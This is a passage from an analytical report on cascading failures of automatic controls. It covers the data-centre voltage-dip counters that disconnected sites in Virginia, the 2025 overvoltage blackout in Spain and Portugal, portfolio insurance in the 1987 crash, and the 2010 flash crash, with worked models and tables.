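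According to Bauer, the Data Center Coalition explained the data centres' caution by saying that cooling is critical after a voltage disturbance and that designs follow the ITIC curve, an industry chart of how deep and how long a voltage dip computer equipment should tolerate. Shalin Savalia, who works on data-centre power systems at Amazon Web Services, writes in POWER Magazine's *3 GW Off PJM, Again* that "a transfer to battery costs nothing and a dropped rack costs everything". The industry was too small to affect the grid when it adopted this approach. It then copied the same designs from campus to campus, and Savalia argues that this copying made the sites trip together, though "no individual setting was wrong".

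Staying connected also carries a risk, because it lets a disturbance reach further into the building than present designs permit. Some sites need only new settings, but others need changes to the manufacturer's software or a redesign that takes years, and Savalia admits that some existing equipment cannot stay connected at all. Savalia still wants data centres to retire counters that keep a campus off the grid for hours, and utilities to publish their reclosing schedules in return so that data centres can design around them.

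The counters look harder to justify than the batteries. The six dips in 2024 lasted about a third of a second in total, so a battery that had carried a site through two could presumably have carried it through the other four. Cooling equipment is a better reason for caution, because it may not have the same battery support. But a counter that keeps an entire site on diesel for hours after the grid has recovered is a very broad remedy for that problem. The site bears little of the burden, because power stations elsewhere have to cut their output and grid operators have to control the voltage.

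### Solar inverters and the Blue Cut fire

Grid operators had already met a similar problem with power generation. In August 2016 the Blue Cut fire, a wildfire in southern California, caused short circuits on transmission lines, and undamaged solar farms stopped supplying power. Solar farms feed the grid through inverters, which convert direct current to alternating current. Many inverters calculated the grid's frequency almost instantly from a voltage wave that a short circuit had distorted. They got a value far below the true frequency and disconnected, as their settings required. Others stopped because the voltage had dipped.

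Some inverters in California measured the frequency wrongly, whereas the counters in Virginia recorded real voltage dips. Although California lost generation and Virginia lost demand, in both cases many devices with similar settings disconnected in response to a fault that the relays had cleared.

PJM and its members approved voluntary ride-through guidelines for inverters in 2019. FERC did not order NERC to write binding national rules until 2023, and NERC submitted the second of three batches on 4 November 2025 (FERC, 2026), more than nine years after the Blue Cut fire. PJM's *Draft of Ride Through Tariff and Manual Revisions for Large Computational Loads* (2026) would guard against the frequency error at Blue Cut by barring data centres from disconnecting solely on an instantaneous frequency measurement.

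### Rules for data centres

NERC's reliability standards did not apply to data centres during any of the three events. On 4 May 2026 NERC issued its most serious kind of alert, *Computational Load Modeling, Studies, Instrumentation, Commissioning, Operations, Protection, and Control*, after finding that grid companies generally lacked adequate procedures for these customers. The alert lists seven actions for grid companies, including collecting data centres' protection settings, studying how much demand a single fault could remove, and installing recorders that capture each site's behaviour during disturbances. The companies had to report their progress by 3 August but faced no penalty for leaving the actions undone, and the alert placed no duty on data centres.

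On 18 June FERC ordered PJM to show that its rules were adequate, noting that they contained no ride-through requirement for large customers. On 16 July it issued *Reliability Standard(s) Pertaining to Computational Load Integration* (2026), which directed NERC to submit a first set of mandatory standards by 31 December 2026 and a plan for further ones by 1 March 2027. The largest of the three events occurred on 22 July, six days after FERC issued that directive.

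Texas moved faster, with ride-through rules that took effect on 1 August 2026. Egan and Choi (2026), in *PJM LCL Ride-through Requirements*, note that these rules exempt sites that were operating, or had approval to connect, by 14 November 2025. The same presentation compares the requirements of two utilities in PJM's area. Dominion requires large customers to ride through at least six reclosing attempts of 50 to 70 milliseconds each, which matches its own reclosing practice. American Electric Power requires them to ride through only two consecutive voltage excursions, so a counter set to three could meet that requirement.

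In September, PJM proposed a common minimum requirement for data centres of 50 megawatts or more that connect at 100 kilovolts or above. Under the draft, a site must stay connected for at least a quarter of a second when the voltage is below half of normal, and for longer when the dip is shallower. It may use less power during a deep dip, but must return to 90 per cent of its earlier demand within two seconds of the voltage recovering. It must carry on as before when the voltage is between 90 and 110 per cent of normal.

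Under PJM's rules, a site also may not disconnect from the grid merely because it has counted a certain number of voltage dips. A site whose equipment needs such a counter must be able to stay connected through at least six dips in 90 seconds.

The draft would have covered the dips of July 2024. The longest lasted 66 milliseconds, well under the quarter of a second, and all six fell within 82 seconds. A site that complied, even under the exception, would have stayed connected. But the exception fits Dominion's current reclosing schedule, and the problem could return if a utility added reclosing attempts or spaced them more closely.

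PJM filed its proposal with FERC on 16 November. PJM Inside Lines' *PJM Proposes New Rules to Protect Grid Reliability* (2026) gives a proposed starting date of 16 January 2027, with one year for existing sites to comply. PJM says the requirements would have reduced the effects of the July event. It already serves around 10,000 megawatts of such demand and forecasts up to 30,000 more by 2030, so how the rules treat new sites may matter more than how they treat existing ones.

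In August, NERC (2026) put its first three data centre standards out for comment. They cover connecting and modelling data centres, exchanging operating data with them, and coordinating their protection and recording disturbances. The standards had passed their final ballot by mid-October (Patel, 2026, *NERC Reliability Standards for Data Centers and Crypto Loads Pass Final Ballot*). This first phase sets no minimum for voltage or frequency ride-through, which NERC expects to add in 2027. Patel (2026), in *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements*, reported on 2 December that NERC and PJM had submitted proposals to FERC in November. As of that date, neither organisation had a binding ride-through rule for data centres in Virginia.

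### How correct were the recloser and the counters?

The recloser worked as designed in both 2024 and 2026, and the dip counters identified in 2024 also followed their settings. As with the zone 3 relays, it is less clear that the counters served the purpose behind those settings. Repeated dips can be a sign that the supply is about to fail, which is presumably why somebody chose to count them. In 2024 they came from one faulty line that the utility was switching on and off, and a counter that measures only voltage cannot distinguish between the two causes. Other equipment did fail, including an arrester that broke in 2024 and a badly assembled joint that came apart in 2026. Wharton also includes Dominion's finding that one data centre fed current back into the fault three times in 2026, so the equipment on the customers' side may not all have worked properly.

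PJM found no relay that had operated wrongly in 2026, and NERC reported none in 2024. No NERC standard applied to the counters, so it means little that they broke none.

The counters disconnected the data centres when the grid needed them to stay connected. Whether the recloser acted correctly is less clear. Trying a line again is useful when the short circuit is temporary, and the recloser could test for this only by trying. But each further attempt on a line that had already failed twice was less likely to succeed, and it exposed thousands of sensitive devices to another dip. In 2024 nobody had examined the recloser and the counters together. By July 2026 NERC's account of how they interact had been public for eighteen months, but the line still reclosed on the old schedule.

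## Disconnections that raise the voltage: the Iberian blackout of 28 April 2025

High voltage may have disconnected the second group of data centres in Virginia, but the grid there kept running. In Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025, high voltage disconnected generators, and each disconnection raised the voltage further. Both mainland grids collapsed within about 90 seconds. According to ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026), it was the most severe European blackout in over 20 years and the first caused by overvoltage. More than 50 million people lost power, some for as long as 16 hours.

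### How losing a generator raises the voltage

A surplus of reactive power raises the voltage, and generators can hold it down by absorbing the surplus. Generators also have overvoltage relays, which disconnect them before high voltage damages their equipment. But a generator that disconnects stops absorbing reactive power as well as supplying output. The surplus then grows, the voltage rises for the remaining generators, and their relays come closer to tripping. The Iberian failure spread this way, whereas in 2003 the lines that tripped shifted their current onto other lines.

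Suppose three solar plants each absorb 100 megavars (Mvar) of reactive power, on a grid where losing 100 Mvar of absorption raises the voltage by 2 kilovolts. Their relays trip at 435, 437 and 439 kilovolts. The grid is at 433 kilovolts when nearby plants reduce their output and absorb 100 Mvar less. The voltage rises to 435 and trips the first plant. Losing that plant raises the voltage to 437, which trips the second, and losing the second raises it to 439, which trips the third. If the grid had started at 420 kilovolts, the same initial reduction would have raised it to only 422, and all three plants would have stayed connected.

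In *The Iberian Blackout*, Albustami and Taha (2025) express this as a ratio, dividing the voltage rise that an event causes at a relay by the gap between the relay's present voltage and its limit. A relay without a time delay trips when the ratio reaches 1. In the example, each trip raises the voltage by 2 kilovolts at a plant that is exactly 2 kilovolts below its limit, so the cascade continues. If the limits were 3 kilovolts apart, the ratio after the first trip would be two-thirds and the other two plants would stay connected.

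### Plants that ignored the voltage

Spanish rules at the time required renewable plants to run at a fixed power factor. The power factor is P/√(P² + Q²), where P is the plant's useful output in megawatts and Q is its reactive power in megavars. Fixing it also fixes the ratio of Q to P. At a power factor of 0.98, for example, a plant absorbs about 0.2 Mvar for every megawatt it produces.

| Output (MW) | Absorption at a fixed power factor of 0.98 (Mvar) |
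|---|---|
| 500 | 102 |
| 300 | 61 |
| 100 | 20 |
| 0 | 0 |

A plant that drops from 500 to 300 megawatts therefore absorbs 41 Mvar less, even if the voltage is already too high, because its controller only keeps the ratio on target. In voltage control mode, the plant would instead measure the voltage and absorb more reactive power as the voltage rose, up to the capacity of its inverters.

Solar and wind plants can also change their output very quickly when market schedules change. Some of the Spanish plants had no limit on how fast they could change output, and the panel found that these changes sometimes had an effect on the voltage comparable to switching a piece of grid equipment on or off.

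### Damping the oscillations

The voltage in Spain had been fluctuating since mid-morning. In the half hour before the collapse, the grid also went through two oscillations, in which power surges back and forth between generators or whole regions. Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*, an account of the panel's report, describes both. The first, from 12:03 to 12:08, had a frequency of 0.63 hertz and came from a power converter in southern Spain. The second, from 12:19 to 12:22, was slower, at about one swing every five seconds, and took place between the Iberian grid and the rest of the continent.

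Large oscillations can split a grid, so the Spanish and French operators followed their agreed protocol for damping them. They switched extra lines into service, reduced Spain's exports to France, and set the direct-current link between the two countries to carry constant power. The oscillations subsided, but the voltage rose.

A high-voltage line both produces and consumes reactive power. Production depends mainly on the voltage and hardly changes with the load, while consumption grows with the square of the current. For example, a line that produces 100 Mvar and consumes 120 Mvar when busy absorbs 20 Mvar overall. If its current halves, its consumption falls to a quarter, or 30 Mvar, and the line supplies a surplus of 70 Mvar. Cutting exports reduced the current on Spanish lines. Switching in more lines added the reactive power they produced and spread the remaining current across more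 lines.

Operators could have used shunt reactors to absorb the surplus, but they had disconnected some of them minutes earlier, when the oscillations pulled the voltage down. Spain's reactors had to be switched by hand. At 12:32 about 58 per cent of the country's reactor capacity was in service.

The panel considers the damping measures successful, and the voltage was still within its permitted range when they ended. EPRI, an American research institute, is more critical in its *Review of the Iberian Peninsula incident investigation* (2026), a study for the power companies Iberdrola and Endesa. It argues that the operators treated symptoms, since oscillations kept returning that morning, and counts more than a hundred manual switching actions that affected the voltage. Even on the panel's account, damping the oscillations used up some of the margin the operators needed to keep the voltage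 within range.

### From normal voltage to blackout

By 12:32 the oscillations had stopped and the voltage had settled below 420 kilovolts on a network with a nominal 400.

| Time | Event | Size |
|---|---|---|
| 12:32:00–12:32:48 | Large renewable plants reduce their output | about 500 MW |
| Same period | Smaller wind and solar plants reduce output or disconnect | 208 MW |
| Same period | Net demand on local grids rises, partly because rooftop solar disconnects | about 317 MW |
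| 12:32:57 | A transformer serving plants near Granada trips | 355 MW |
| 12:33:16 | Solar plants near Badajoz disconnect | 727 MW |
| 12:33:17–12:33:18 | Wind and solar plants in five provinces disconnect | 928 MW |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal start to fall out of step with the rest of Europe | |
| 12:33:21 | The last alternating-current lines to France open | |
| 12:33:24 | The direct-current link to France stops | |

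If the large renewable plants were running at a power factor of 0.98, their 500-megawatt reduction removed about 100 Mvar of reactive power absorption. The Granada trip removed less generation but 165 Mvar of absorption. A plant's output is therefore a poor predictor of how much its disconnection will raise the voltage.

The Granada trip is also odd because the 400-kilovolt grid was at only 417.9 kilovolts at the time. Modern Power Systems' *Six months after the Iberian blackout* explains that the relay was on the other side of the transformer, where the nominal voltage is 220 kilovolts. A transformer's ratio is adjustable, but each adjustment is typically delayed by 30 seconds or more so that brief changes don't trigger it. If the main grid's voltage rises suddenly while the ratio is still set for a lower voltage, the plant's side can exceed its limit while the main grid looks normal. For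 instance, 417.9 kilovolts becomes about 230 at a ratio of 400 to 220, but about 246 at 400 to 235. Operators who watched only the main grid could not tell how close such a relay was to tripping.

The Badajoz plants disconnected 19 seconds later. The last readings at their substations before that were between 429.9 and 434.0 kilovolts, according to ESIG's *Blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025* (2025), slides on the panel's earlier factual report. The third group followed within two seconds. Its size is uncertain. The change in frequency suggested a loss of more than 1,100 megawatts, not 928, and Red Eléctrica's *Incidente 28 abril 2025* (2025), a presentation by Spain's grid operator, puts it at about 1,170. When the factual report came out in October 2025, the panel did not know why most of that group had tripped. Overvoltage explains the first trips well, but there is less evidence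 that it caused the later ones, when the cascade was speeding up.

The panel judged that only automatic equipment, such as generators in voltage control mode, could have controlled the voltage in the last 38 seconds. The panel's simulations showed that a larger reserve of reactive power could have prevented the cascade.

### Load shedding for the wrong emergency

With so much generation gone, the frequency fell. Automatic relays then began to disconnect customers and the pumps of hydroelectric storage plants. This defence, known as load shedding, is meant to reduce demand to match the remaining generation. The panel found that the schemes in both countries met their requirements, but they could not stop high voltage from causing generators to disconnect.

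Load shedding may even have raised the voltage further. Disconnecting customers reduces the current on the lines, so the lines consume less reactive power. The Spanish government's June 2025 report raised this possibility, according to Industrial News' *Iberia blackout caused by ‘overvoltage’ and ‘chain reaction’ says Spain*, and EPRI makes the same point about such schemes in general. Disconnecting a neighbourhood also disconnects its rooftop solar panels, which removes some of the generation that the scheme is meant to preserve. But the grid was already losing synchronism when load shedding began, so the shedding probably made little difference to the outcome.

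The panel tested whether more inertia would have kept the Iberian grid synchronised with the rest of Europe, and found that it would not. Inertia from heavy spinning generators slows changes in frequency, and another popular explanation for the blackout is that Spain had too few of these generators. UKERC's *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* (2026), by a British energy research centre, also rejects the claim that too much renewable energy caused the collapse. The way renewable plants controlled their reactive power did contribute, but that was a regulatory choice, and the panel considers the technology needed to change it already available.

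### No room above 435 kilovolts

Most of Europe keeps its 400-kilovolt grids between 380 and 420 kilovolts. Spain occasionally allowed up to 435, as its regulator confirmed to the panel. Yet Spanish rules required plants to stay connected only up to 435 or 440 kilovolts, depending on when they entered service.

| Grid's upper limit | Margin for a plant that may leave at 435 kV | Margin for a plant that may leave at 440 kV |
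|---|---|---|
| 435 kV (Spain) | 0 | 5 kV |
| 420 kV (Portugal and most of Europe) | 15 kV | 20 kV |

A plant could therefore disconnect even when it obeyed its connection rules and the operator kept the voltage within Spain's limit. The two limits made sense separately, since a wide operating range gives operators freedom and a plant needs protection from damage, but together they left older plants no safety margin.

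A lower voltage limit might have given the rest of the network more room to absorb the effect of a trip. It would not have prevented every trip, because the Granada transformer disconnected while the main grid was still below 420 kilovolts.

### How correct were the controllers?

Iberia's controllers give a less tidy set of answers to the three questions than the relays of 1965 and 2003 did.

| Controller | Did what its designer intended? | Complied with its rules? | Did what the grid needed? |
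|---|---|---|---|
| Renewable plants at fixed power factor | Yes | Generally yes | No |
| Overvoltage relays at power plants | Probably, where records exist | Often not | No |
| Conventional plants' voltage control | Unclear | Disputed | Not sufficiently |
| Operators damping the oscillations | Yes | They followed the agreed protocol | Only in part |
| Load shedding | Yes | Yes | It could not stop this kind of collapse |

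The plants running at a fixed power factor are the closest example of controllers that each worked correctly but together caused harm. They kept the power factor the rules required, and as a result they absorbed less reactive power when the grid needed them to absorb more.

Many overvoltage relays, however, were not set as the rules required. Some plants had relay limits lower than the rules allowed, and some relays tripped instantly when a short delay would have let a brief spike pass. Such a relay can still do what it was set to do, but the person who set it may have broken the rules, so it would be misleading to say that everything worked. Not every relay can be classified, because several plant owners told the investigators they had no fault records for disconnections before the blackout, according to pv magazine.

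Conventional plants, such as gas and nuclear stations, did have to respond to the voltage. Under a procedure dating from 2000, those above 30 megawatts used the voltage at their connection point to calculate how much reactive power to supply or absorb. A plant passed if it met the requirement in at least nine of the twelve samples taken each hour, or 75 per cent. On the morning of the blackout several large plants fell below this threshold. (The threshold is a share of the time, although pv magazine describes the plants as delivering less than 75 per cent of the required output.) The panel did not decide whether they had broken the rules, since some might have had exemptions.

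The procedure set no time limit for a plant to respond, so even a plant with a perfect score could have been too slow to help in the final seconds. A plant also paid no penalty for missing its target. Red Eléctrica calculated each plant's target only afterwards, for payments and monthly reports, so its control room had no live figure for the shortfall.

Better compliance could have changed the outcome, because a correctly set relay might have kept the first plants connected. But the rules allowed plants to run at a fixed power factor, allowed slow voltage control and left some plants no margin above the grid's voltage limit. Even if every plant had followed the rules, the grid would still have been vulnerable to a somewhat larger disturbance.

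### Who was responsible

The panel's members came from grid operators and regulators across Europe, including those of Spain and Portugal. Its mandate excluded assigning legal liability, which it left to national authorities.

Red Eléctrica (2025) blames the plants. It says the reactors and capacitors on its network worked correctly but could not replace the fast voltage control that certain plants were obliged to provide. It also says it had scheduled enough plants to control the voltage and that the grid's inertia was above ENTSO-E's recommended level.

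The large generating companies blame Red Eléctrica, the grid operator. Marina Serrano, who heads their association Aelec, argued in June 2026 that the operator had run the grid that day with the year's lowest level of synchronous generation, the kind that conventional plants provide. Bolsamania's *Las grandes eléctricas insisten en culpar a REE del apagón* (2026) reports that she also accused the operator of failing to fix a weakness in voltage control despite repeated warnings. EPRI's study for two of those companies found that the operator had scheduled fewer voltage-controlling plants than on any other day of 2025.

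One decision illustrates the dispute. On the evening of 27 April, a generating unit in Andalusia became unavailable for the following day. Red Eléctrica replaced it overnight, but after a grid security check in the morning decided it needed no replacement for the rest of the day. That decision might have been sound if the remaining plants had given all the support expected of them, but if Red Eléctrica knew from past performance that they often did not, it should have scheduled more plants. The panel's finding that extra reactive power could have stopped the cascade is compatible with both positions, because it does not establish who should have supplied that power.

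The Spanish government's report criticised both sides but gave the operator a large share of the responsibility because of its planning. The legal question is now before the CNMC, Spain's energy and competition regulator, which opened 19 proceedings against energy plants in April 2026 and more soon after. Ara's *Competition points to Red Eléctrica for its role during the blackout* (2026) reports that some of the suspected breaches had lasted for long periods. But CNMC (2026) cautions that these cases do not in themselves attribute the blackout to the companies, and some concern conduct on other days. A company may also have caused the collapse without breaking a rule.

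### Recommendations and what has followed

The panel mainly recommends making voltage control automatic. It wants generators to use voltage control mode wherever possible, and grid operators to automate their shunt reactors and monitor their reactive power reserves in real time. It also wants plants to change output more gradually, so that market schedules don't cause sudden jumps in voltage.

The panel says that Spain should keep its 400-kilovolt grid between 380 and 420 kilovolts, and that grid operators should check that plants' overvoltage settings suit the system. Small solar installations should have to stay connected during periods of high voltage. The panel also asks operators to investigate every unexpected disconnection, even when it does no harm, because this could reveal a badly set relay before it contributes to a cascade. The panel recommends load-shedding schemes that detect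 fast changes in voltage and avoid disconnecting areas that are feeding solar power into the grid.

All these recommendations are voluntary, and following up on them is not part of the panel's job. Similar problems had appeared in a 2024 grid failure in south-eastern Europe, and the panel amended two recommendations from the investigation of that failure to cover rapid rises in voltage.

Spain had already taken several measures by March 2026, before the final report, according to PV Tech's *Combination of voltage and oscillation caused Iberian blackout, says ENTSO-E report* (2026). That month, CNMC (2026) called for further steps against abrupt voltage changes and for better coordination between grid operators. It also drew attention to connection equipment that several producers share. EPRI found that many renewable plants connect through shared substations, where a single overvoltage relay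 can disconnect every plant that uses the substation.

In November 2026 the CNMC cut Red Eléctrica's incentive payment for its 2025 operations by 84 per cent, partly because the operator had sharply increased its use of gas plants to stabilise the grid, according to Economía Digital's *La CNMC castiga a Red Eléctrica por disparar el uso de gas* (2026). Yet the operator is also criticised for scheduling too few conventional plants on the day of the blackout. Renewable plants in voltage control mode could ease this conflict, because they can absorb reactive power without burning gas.

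The sanctions are moving slowly. By early December 2026 the CNMC had calculated its first proposed fines, all for minor infringements, which carry a maximum fine of 600,000 euros, according to Qué!'s *La CNMC prepara las primeras multas por el apagón* (2026). El Español's *La CNMC ya tiene cuantificadas las primeras sanciones por el apagón* (2026) reports that the regulator had classed only three cases as very serious, including those against Iberdrola and Red Eléctrica's parent company, Redeia. The CNMC expects to close about fifty cases in March 2027 but is leaving Red Eléctrica's until last, according to Qué!'s *Las multas de la CNMC por el gran apagón eléctrico* (2026).

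## Trading rules that sell because prices fell: 1987, 2010 and after

When many investors follow a rule to sell after share prices fall, their sales can lower prices further and trigger more sales, in a loop like the one that raised the voltage in Spain. The rule may be sensible for any one investor, since owning fewer shares limits the next loss.

### Portfolio insurance in October 1987

In the 1980s, American pension funds and other large investors adopted a rule of this kind, known as portfolio insurance. An investor who fears a fall can buy a put option, the right to sell shares later at a price fixed now, but options are expensive. The firm Leland O'Brien Rubinstein offered a substitute strategy, in which a fund could get much the same protection by selling as the market fell and buying back as it rose. Funds often traded stock-index futures, contracts whose value follows a share index,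 because these were cheaper and quicker to sell than hundreds of separate shares.

Suppose a fund has $60 million in shares and $40 million in cash, and its total must never drop below $80 million. Its rule is to hold shares worth three times its cushion, the amount by which the total exceeds that floor. (Most insurers used more complicated formulas taken from option pricing, but the effect was similar.) If share prices fall by 10 per cent, the shares are worth $54 million and the cushion shrinks from $20 million to $14 million. The fund can now hold only $42 million in shares, so it sells $12 million. However far prices fall, the fund can keep selling this way without breaching the floor, as long as prices never drop by more than a third between sales.

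A single fund can count on that. But if a thousand such funds together try to sell $12 billion of shares at once, their own orders may push the price down another 10 per cent before they find buyers. Each fund's shares are then worth $48.6 million and its cushion is down to $8.6 million, so it has to sell $22.8 million of shares instead of $12 million.

The real sums were at least as large. In stories.finance's *Investigating the 1987 Stock Market Crash*, a member of the presidential task force on the crash recalls that investors were protecting $60 billion to $90 billion of shares in this way, and that the insurers had sold the idea to too many investors. The Presidential Task Force on Market Mechanisms (1988), often called the Brady Commission, found that the trouble began with ordinary bad news about the trade deficit and a tax bill. Prices fell by more than 10 per cent between Wednesday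 14 October and Friday 16 October. The formulas required sales of at least $12 billion, but the insurers had sold less than $4 billion by Friday evening.

Other traders could guess that the portfolio insurers had more to sell, and some sold first. On Monday 19 October the insurers sold roughly $6 billion of shares and futures, and the Dow Jones average fell by 22.6 per cent, still its largest one-day percentage loss. The rule failed to protect funds as intended because its designers had assumed that a fund could always sell at close to the current price.

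The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates American futures markets, doubted that the insurers had caused the crash. In the theory it examined, insurers sell futures, making them cheap compared with the shares in the index. Arbitrageurs, traders who profit from such price gaps, buy the futures and sell the shares. Share prices then fall, and the insurers sell again. The CFTC (1988) argued that this theory relied on assumptions that might not match how people traded. It said the loop described, at most, a brief realignment between the two markets that was a result of the general fall in prices rather than its cause.

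Later prices partly support the CFTC. If forced selling alone had pushed shares down, they should have recovered soon afterwards, but the S&P 500 index did not regain its August 1987 peak until 1989. Markets also fell steeply in countries with hardly any portfolio insurance. Investors had probably changed their minds about what shares were worth, which may explain much of the fall. But a backlog of several billion dollars in automatic sales better explains why so much of the fall came in one day. According to the Los Angeles Times (1988), the task force found that portfolio insurance had made the crash worse both directly and indirectly, and that it could happen again without new safeguards.

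### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

In 2010 a single large order was enough to start a crash, though people still argue over how much it contributed. The standard account is the *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*, which the staffs of the CFTC and the SEC, the regulator of American share trading, released on 30 September 2010.

Prices were already falling that day on economic news from Europe. At 14:32 New York time a mutual fund company, which the press identified as Waddell & Reed, began to sell 75,000 E-mini futures. An E-mini is worth $50 times the level of the S&P 500, so the order was worth about $4.1 billion. The company wanted to hedge, or offset, the risk on shares it already owned. It used a program that aimed to sell at 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price and however long it took.

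High-frequency trading firms, whose programs trade constantly but hold very little for long, bought some of the contracts, as did investors who wanted to keep them. Arbitrageurs spread the selling to the stock market by buying E-minis and selling shares, or units in funds that held shares.

| New York time | Event |
|---|---|
| 14:32 | The program starts selling |
| 14:32–14:45 | It sells about 35,000 contracts |
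| 14:45:13–14:45:27 | High-frequency firms trade over 27,000 contracts but add only about 200 to their holdings |
| 14:45:28 | Offers to buy have shrunk to fewer than 1,050 contracts, and trading pauses |
| 14:45:33 | Trading resumes and the price steadies |
| 14:40–15:00 | Over 20,000 trades in more than 300 securities take place at prices at least 60 per cent away from those of 14:40 |
| 15:08 | The E-mini is almost back to its earlier price |

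In the fourteen seconds before the pause, the high-frequency firms were mostly trading the same contracts repeatedly among themselves. Each firm had a limit on how much it would hold, so it sold soon after it bought, often to another high-frequency firm. Hardly any of the contracts reached an investor who meant to keep them.

The exchange's software stopped the fall. Many traders had left stop orders, which turn into orders to sell once the price drops to a chosen level, so one sale can trigger the next. When the software detected that a chain of stop orders would move the E-mini more than six index points, it halted trading for five seconds. Traders could still enter, change or cancel orders, but no trades could take place. Buyers came back, and the price recovered. The pause gave people and programs time to respond, which the market was otherwise too tightly coupled to allow. Halts in individual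 shares worked less well on 24 August 2015.

The pause covered only the E-mini. The market-wide circuit breakers that exchanges had introduced after 1987 were not triggered, because prices had not fallen far enough. In the stock market, many trading firms had switched off their programs or moved their offers far from the current price while they checked whether the data were right. There were then few buyers left for small investors' stop orders, and some were filled at stub quotes, which were offers at absurd prices, such as one cent. Firms posted them because exchange rules required them to quote some price at all times, and nobody expected them to result in trades. Exchanges cancelled the most extreme trades afterwards, and the SEC banned stub quotes later that year.

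### How a volume target can feed itself

The program sells at nine per cent of market volume, so it sells quickly only when the market is busy. This rate is less cautious than it sounds, because the program's own sales count as volume, and so does every resale of the contracts it has sold. *Positive Feedback and the Flash Crash* (2010), a blog post written after the regulators' report came out, describes a loop in which selling raised volume and higher volume sped up the selling.

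A simple model shows how strong the loop can be. Let V be the number of contracts that everyone else trades in a minute for their own reasons, S the number that the program sells, and r the number of times each of those contracts is resold within the minute. The total volume is then V + S + rS. The program aims for 9 per cent of it:

S = 0.09(V + (1 + r)S), which gives S = 0.09V / (1 − 0.09(1 + r)).

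Without resales, the program's selling rate settles at about 0.10V. It settles at about 0.20V if each contract is resold five times, and at 9V if each is resold ten times. The program approaches these rates in steps because it bases its sales on the previous minute's volume. The table assumes that outside volume stays at 10,000 contracts a minute.

| Contracts sold in | No resales | Five resales | Ten resales |
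|---|---|---|---|
| Minute 1 | 900 | 900 | 900 |
| Minute 2 | 981 | 1,386 | 1,791 |
| Minute 5 | 989 | 1,867 | 4,411 |
| Minute 10 | 989 | 1,952 | 8,606 |
| Final rate, if the order never ran out | 989 | 1,957 | 90,000 |
| Minutes needed to sell 75,000 | 76 | 40 | 13 |

All three programs have the same setting and start at the same speed. The only difference is what other traders do with the contracts they buy. Somewhat above ten resales, the denominator reaches zero and sales never settle. This is similar to the water tank problem from the beginning of the report, because whether the setting is safe depends on what else is connected to the same market.

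On 6 May the whole order took about 20 minutes to execute. The CFTC and SEC staff compared this with an earlier sale by the same company, in which the first 75,000 contracts took more than five hours. For that sale, the company used manual trading and programs that took account of price and time as well as volume.

The model omits price and treats outside volume as fixed, although frightened investors were also trading more. The true value of r is also unknown, and it must have changed from minute to minute. Selling 35,000 contracts in 13 minutes at no more than 9 per cent of volume implies that at least 30,000 contracts a minute were changing hands. That is more than twice the day's average, but it does not show how much of the increase came from resales and how much from other people's selling.

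### Who caused the crash?

CME Group, which runs the E-mini market, objected to the attention the order received. It said the order was a genuine hedge against part of the risk in a $75 billion portfolio (CME Group, 2010). The order made up 1.3 per cent of the 5.7 million E-minis traded that day and less than 9 per cent of the volume while the program was selling. CME Group added that its markets had functioned properly and that its safeguards, including the automatic pause, had worked as designed.

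CME Group had an obvious interest in defending its market, but the figures are useful. They are less reassuring than they look, because volume counts a contract ten times if it changes hands ten times. It is more useful to compare the order with the amount other traders were willing to hold.

Such a comparison requires records of who traded. For *The Flash Crash*, Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues obtained data from the regulator that identified the account behind every E-mini trade from 3 to 6 May, covering over 15,000 accounts. Using only the three days before the crash, they looked for accounts that traded a lot but finished each minute and each day with small holdings. They called the 16 busiest of these high-frequency traders and about 190 others market makers.

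The two groups together never held more than 6,000 contracts, less than a tenth of the order. In the minutes before the pause, long-term investors sold about 30,000 more contracts than other long-term investors bought. Traders who were probably selling shares at the same time bought most of the difference. The single program sold 35,000 contracts over roughly the same period, about as many as the entire difference. This suggests that the order mattered far more than its size, 1.3 per cent of a day's trading, would imply. It doesn't prove that prices would have held without the order, because some of the buyers came only after prices had dropped.

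Kirilenko and colleagues compared changes in each group's holdings with changes in price, second by second. Their best-known finding is that high-frequency traders tended to buy as prices rose and sell as prices fell, and that this pattern stayed the same during the crash, although the market makers' pattern changed. People have cited this finding in defence of high-frequency trading, since the firms neither panicked nor did anything new.

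But a rule can stay the same and do more harm when conditions change. The high-frequency firms had always kept their holdings small and sold quickly when prices turned down, which matters little when there are plenty of buyers. Shortly before the pause they sold about 2,000 contracts, and the price dropped considerably further as they sold. Kirilenko and colleagues do not claim that the selling caused the drop, because holdings and prices influence each other. Their data also covered only completed trades, so they could not tell who had withdrawn offers to buy, although the lack of such offers was a large part of the problem. Their work was not fully independent of the official account, because all four had worked for the CFTC as employees or contractors and the official report drew on an early version of their analysis.

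Another dispute was about how the program placed its orders. Nanex, a market data company, argued that the program only offered contracts and waited for buyers, which would make it hard to blame for pushing the price down. The finance researchers Menkveld and Yueshen studied the seller's own trades and found that only half its orders worked this way. The other half were market orders, which take the best price available at once. Menkveld and Yueshen also suggested that the usual link between the prices of the E-mini and the main S&P 500 fund may have broken during the crash, which would have left the E-mini without some of its usual buyers.

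In 2015 American authorities accused another trader, Navinder Sarao, of contributing to the crash. Working from his parents' house in west London, he had used a program to place large orders to sell E-minis, which he meant to cancel before anyone could accept them. This practice, called spoofing, works because other traders take large sell orders as a sign that prices are about to fall. The CFTC alleged that on 6 May 2010 his orders were worth $170 million to $200 million and made up 20% to 30% of all sell orders in the order book. He pleaded guilty to spoofing and wire fraud in 2016, and in 2020 a judge in Chicago sentenced him to a year of home confinement.

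Sarao's guilt does not establish what caused the crash. He switched the program off at about 14:40, roughly five minutes before the price reached its lowest point, and he had spoofed on many other days without a crash. His orders could still have helped reduce the number of buyers beforehand. Programs that read the order book and sold because of his orders were acting on false input, so they could each have been working correctly even though someone in the market was breaking the rules.

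Bart Chilton, then a CFTC commissioner, had already concluded that there was "no one culprit". In *Crash Cart*, Chilton (2010) put much of the blame on the links between markets, which let arbitrageurs spread the disruption within minutes. His account seems the best reading of the evidence, though it doesn't mean that every factor mattered equally. The order was unusually large and the program unusually insensitive to price, and the company could have changed either. Yet the program sold its last 40,000 contracts after the pause, while prices were recovering, and the same rule did far less harm once buyers had returned.

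### Judging the selling program

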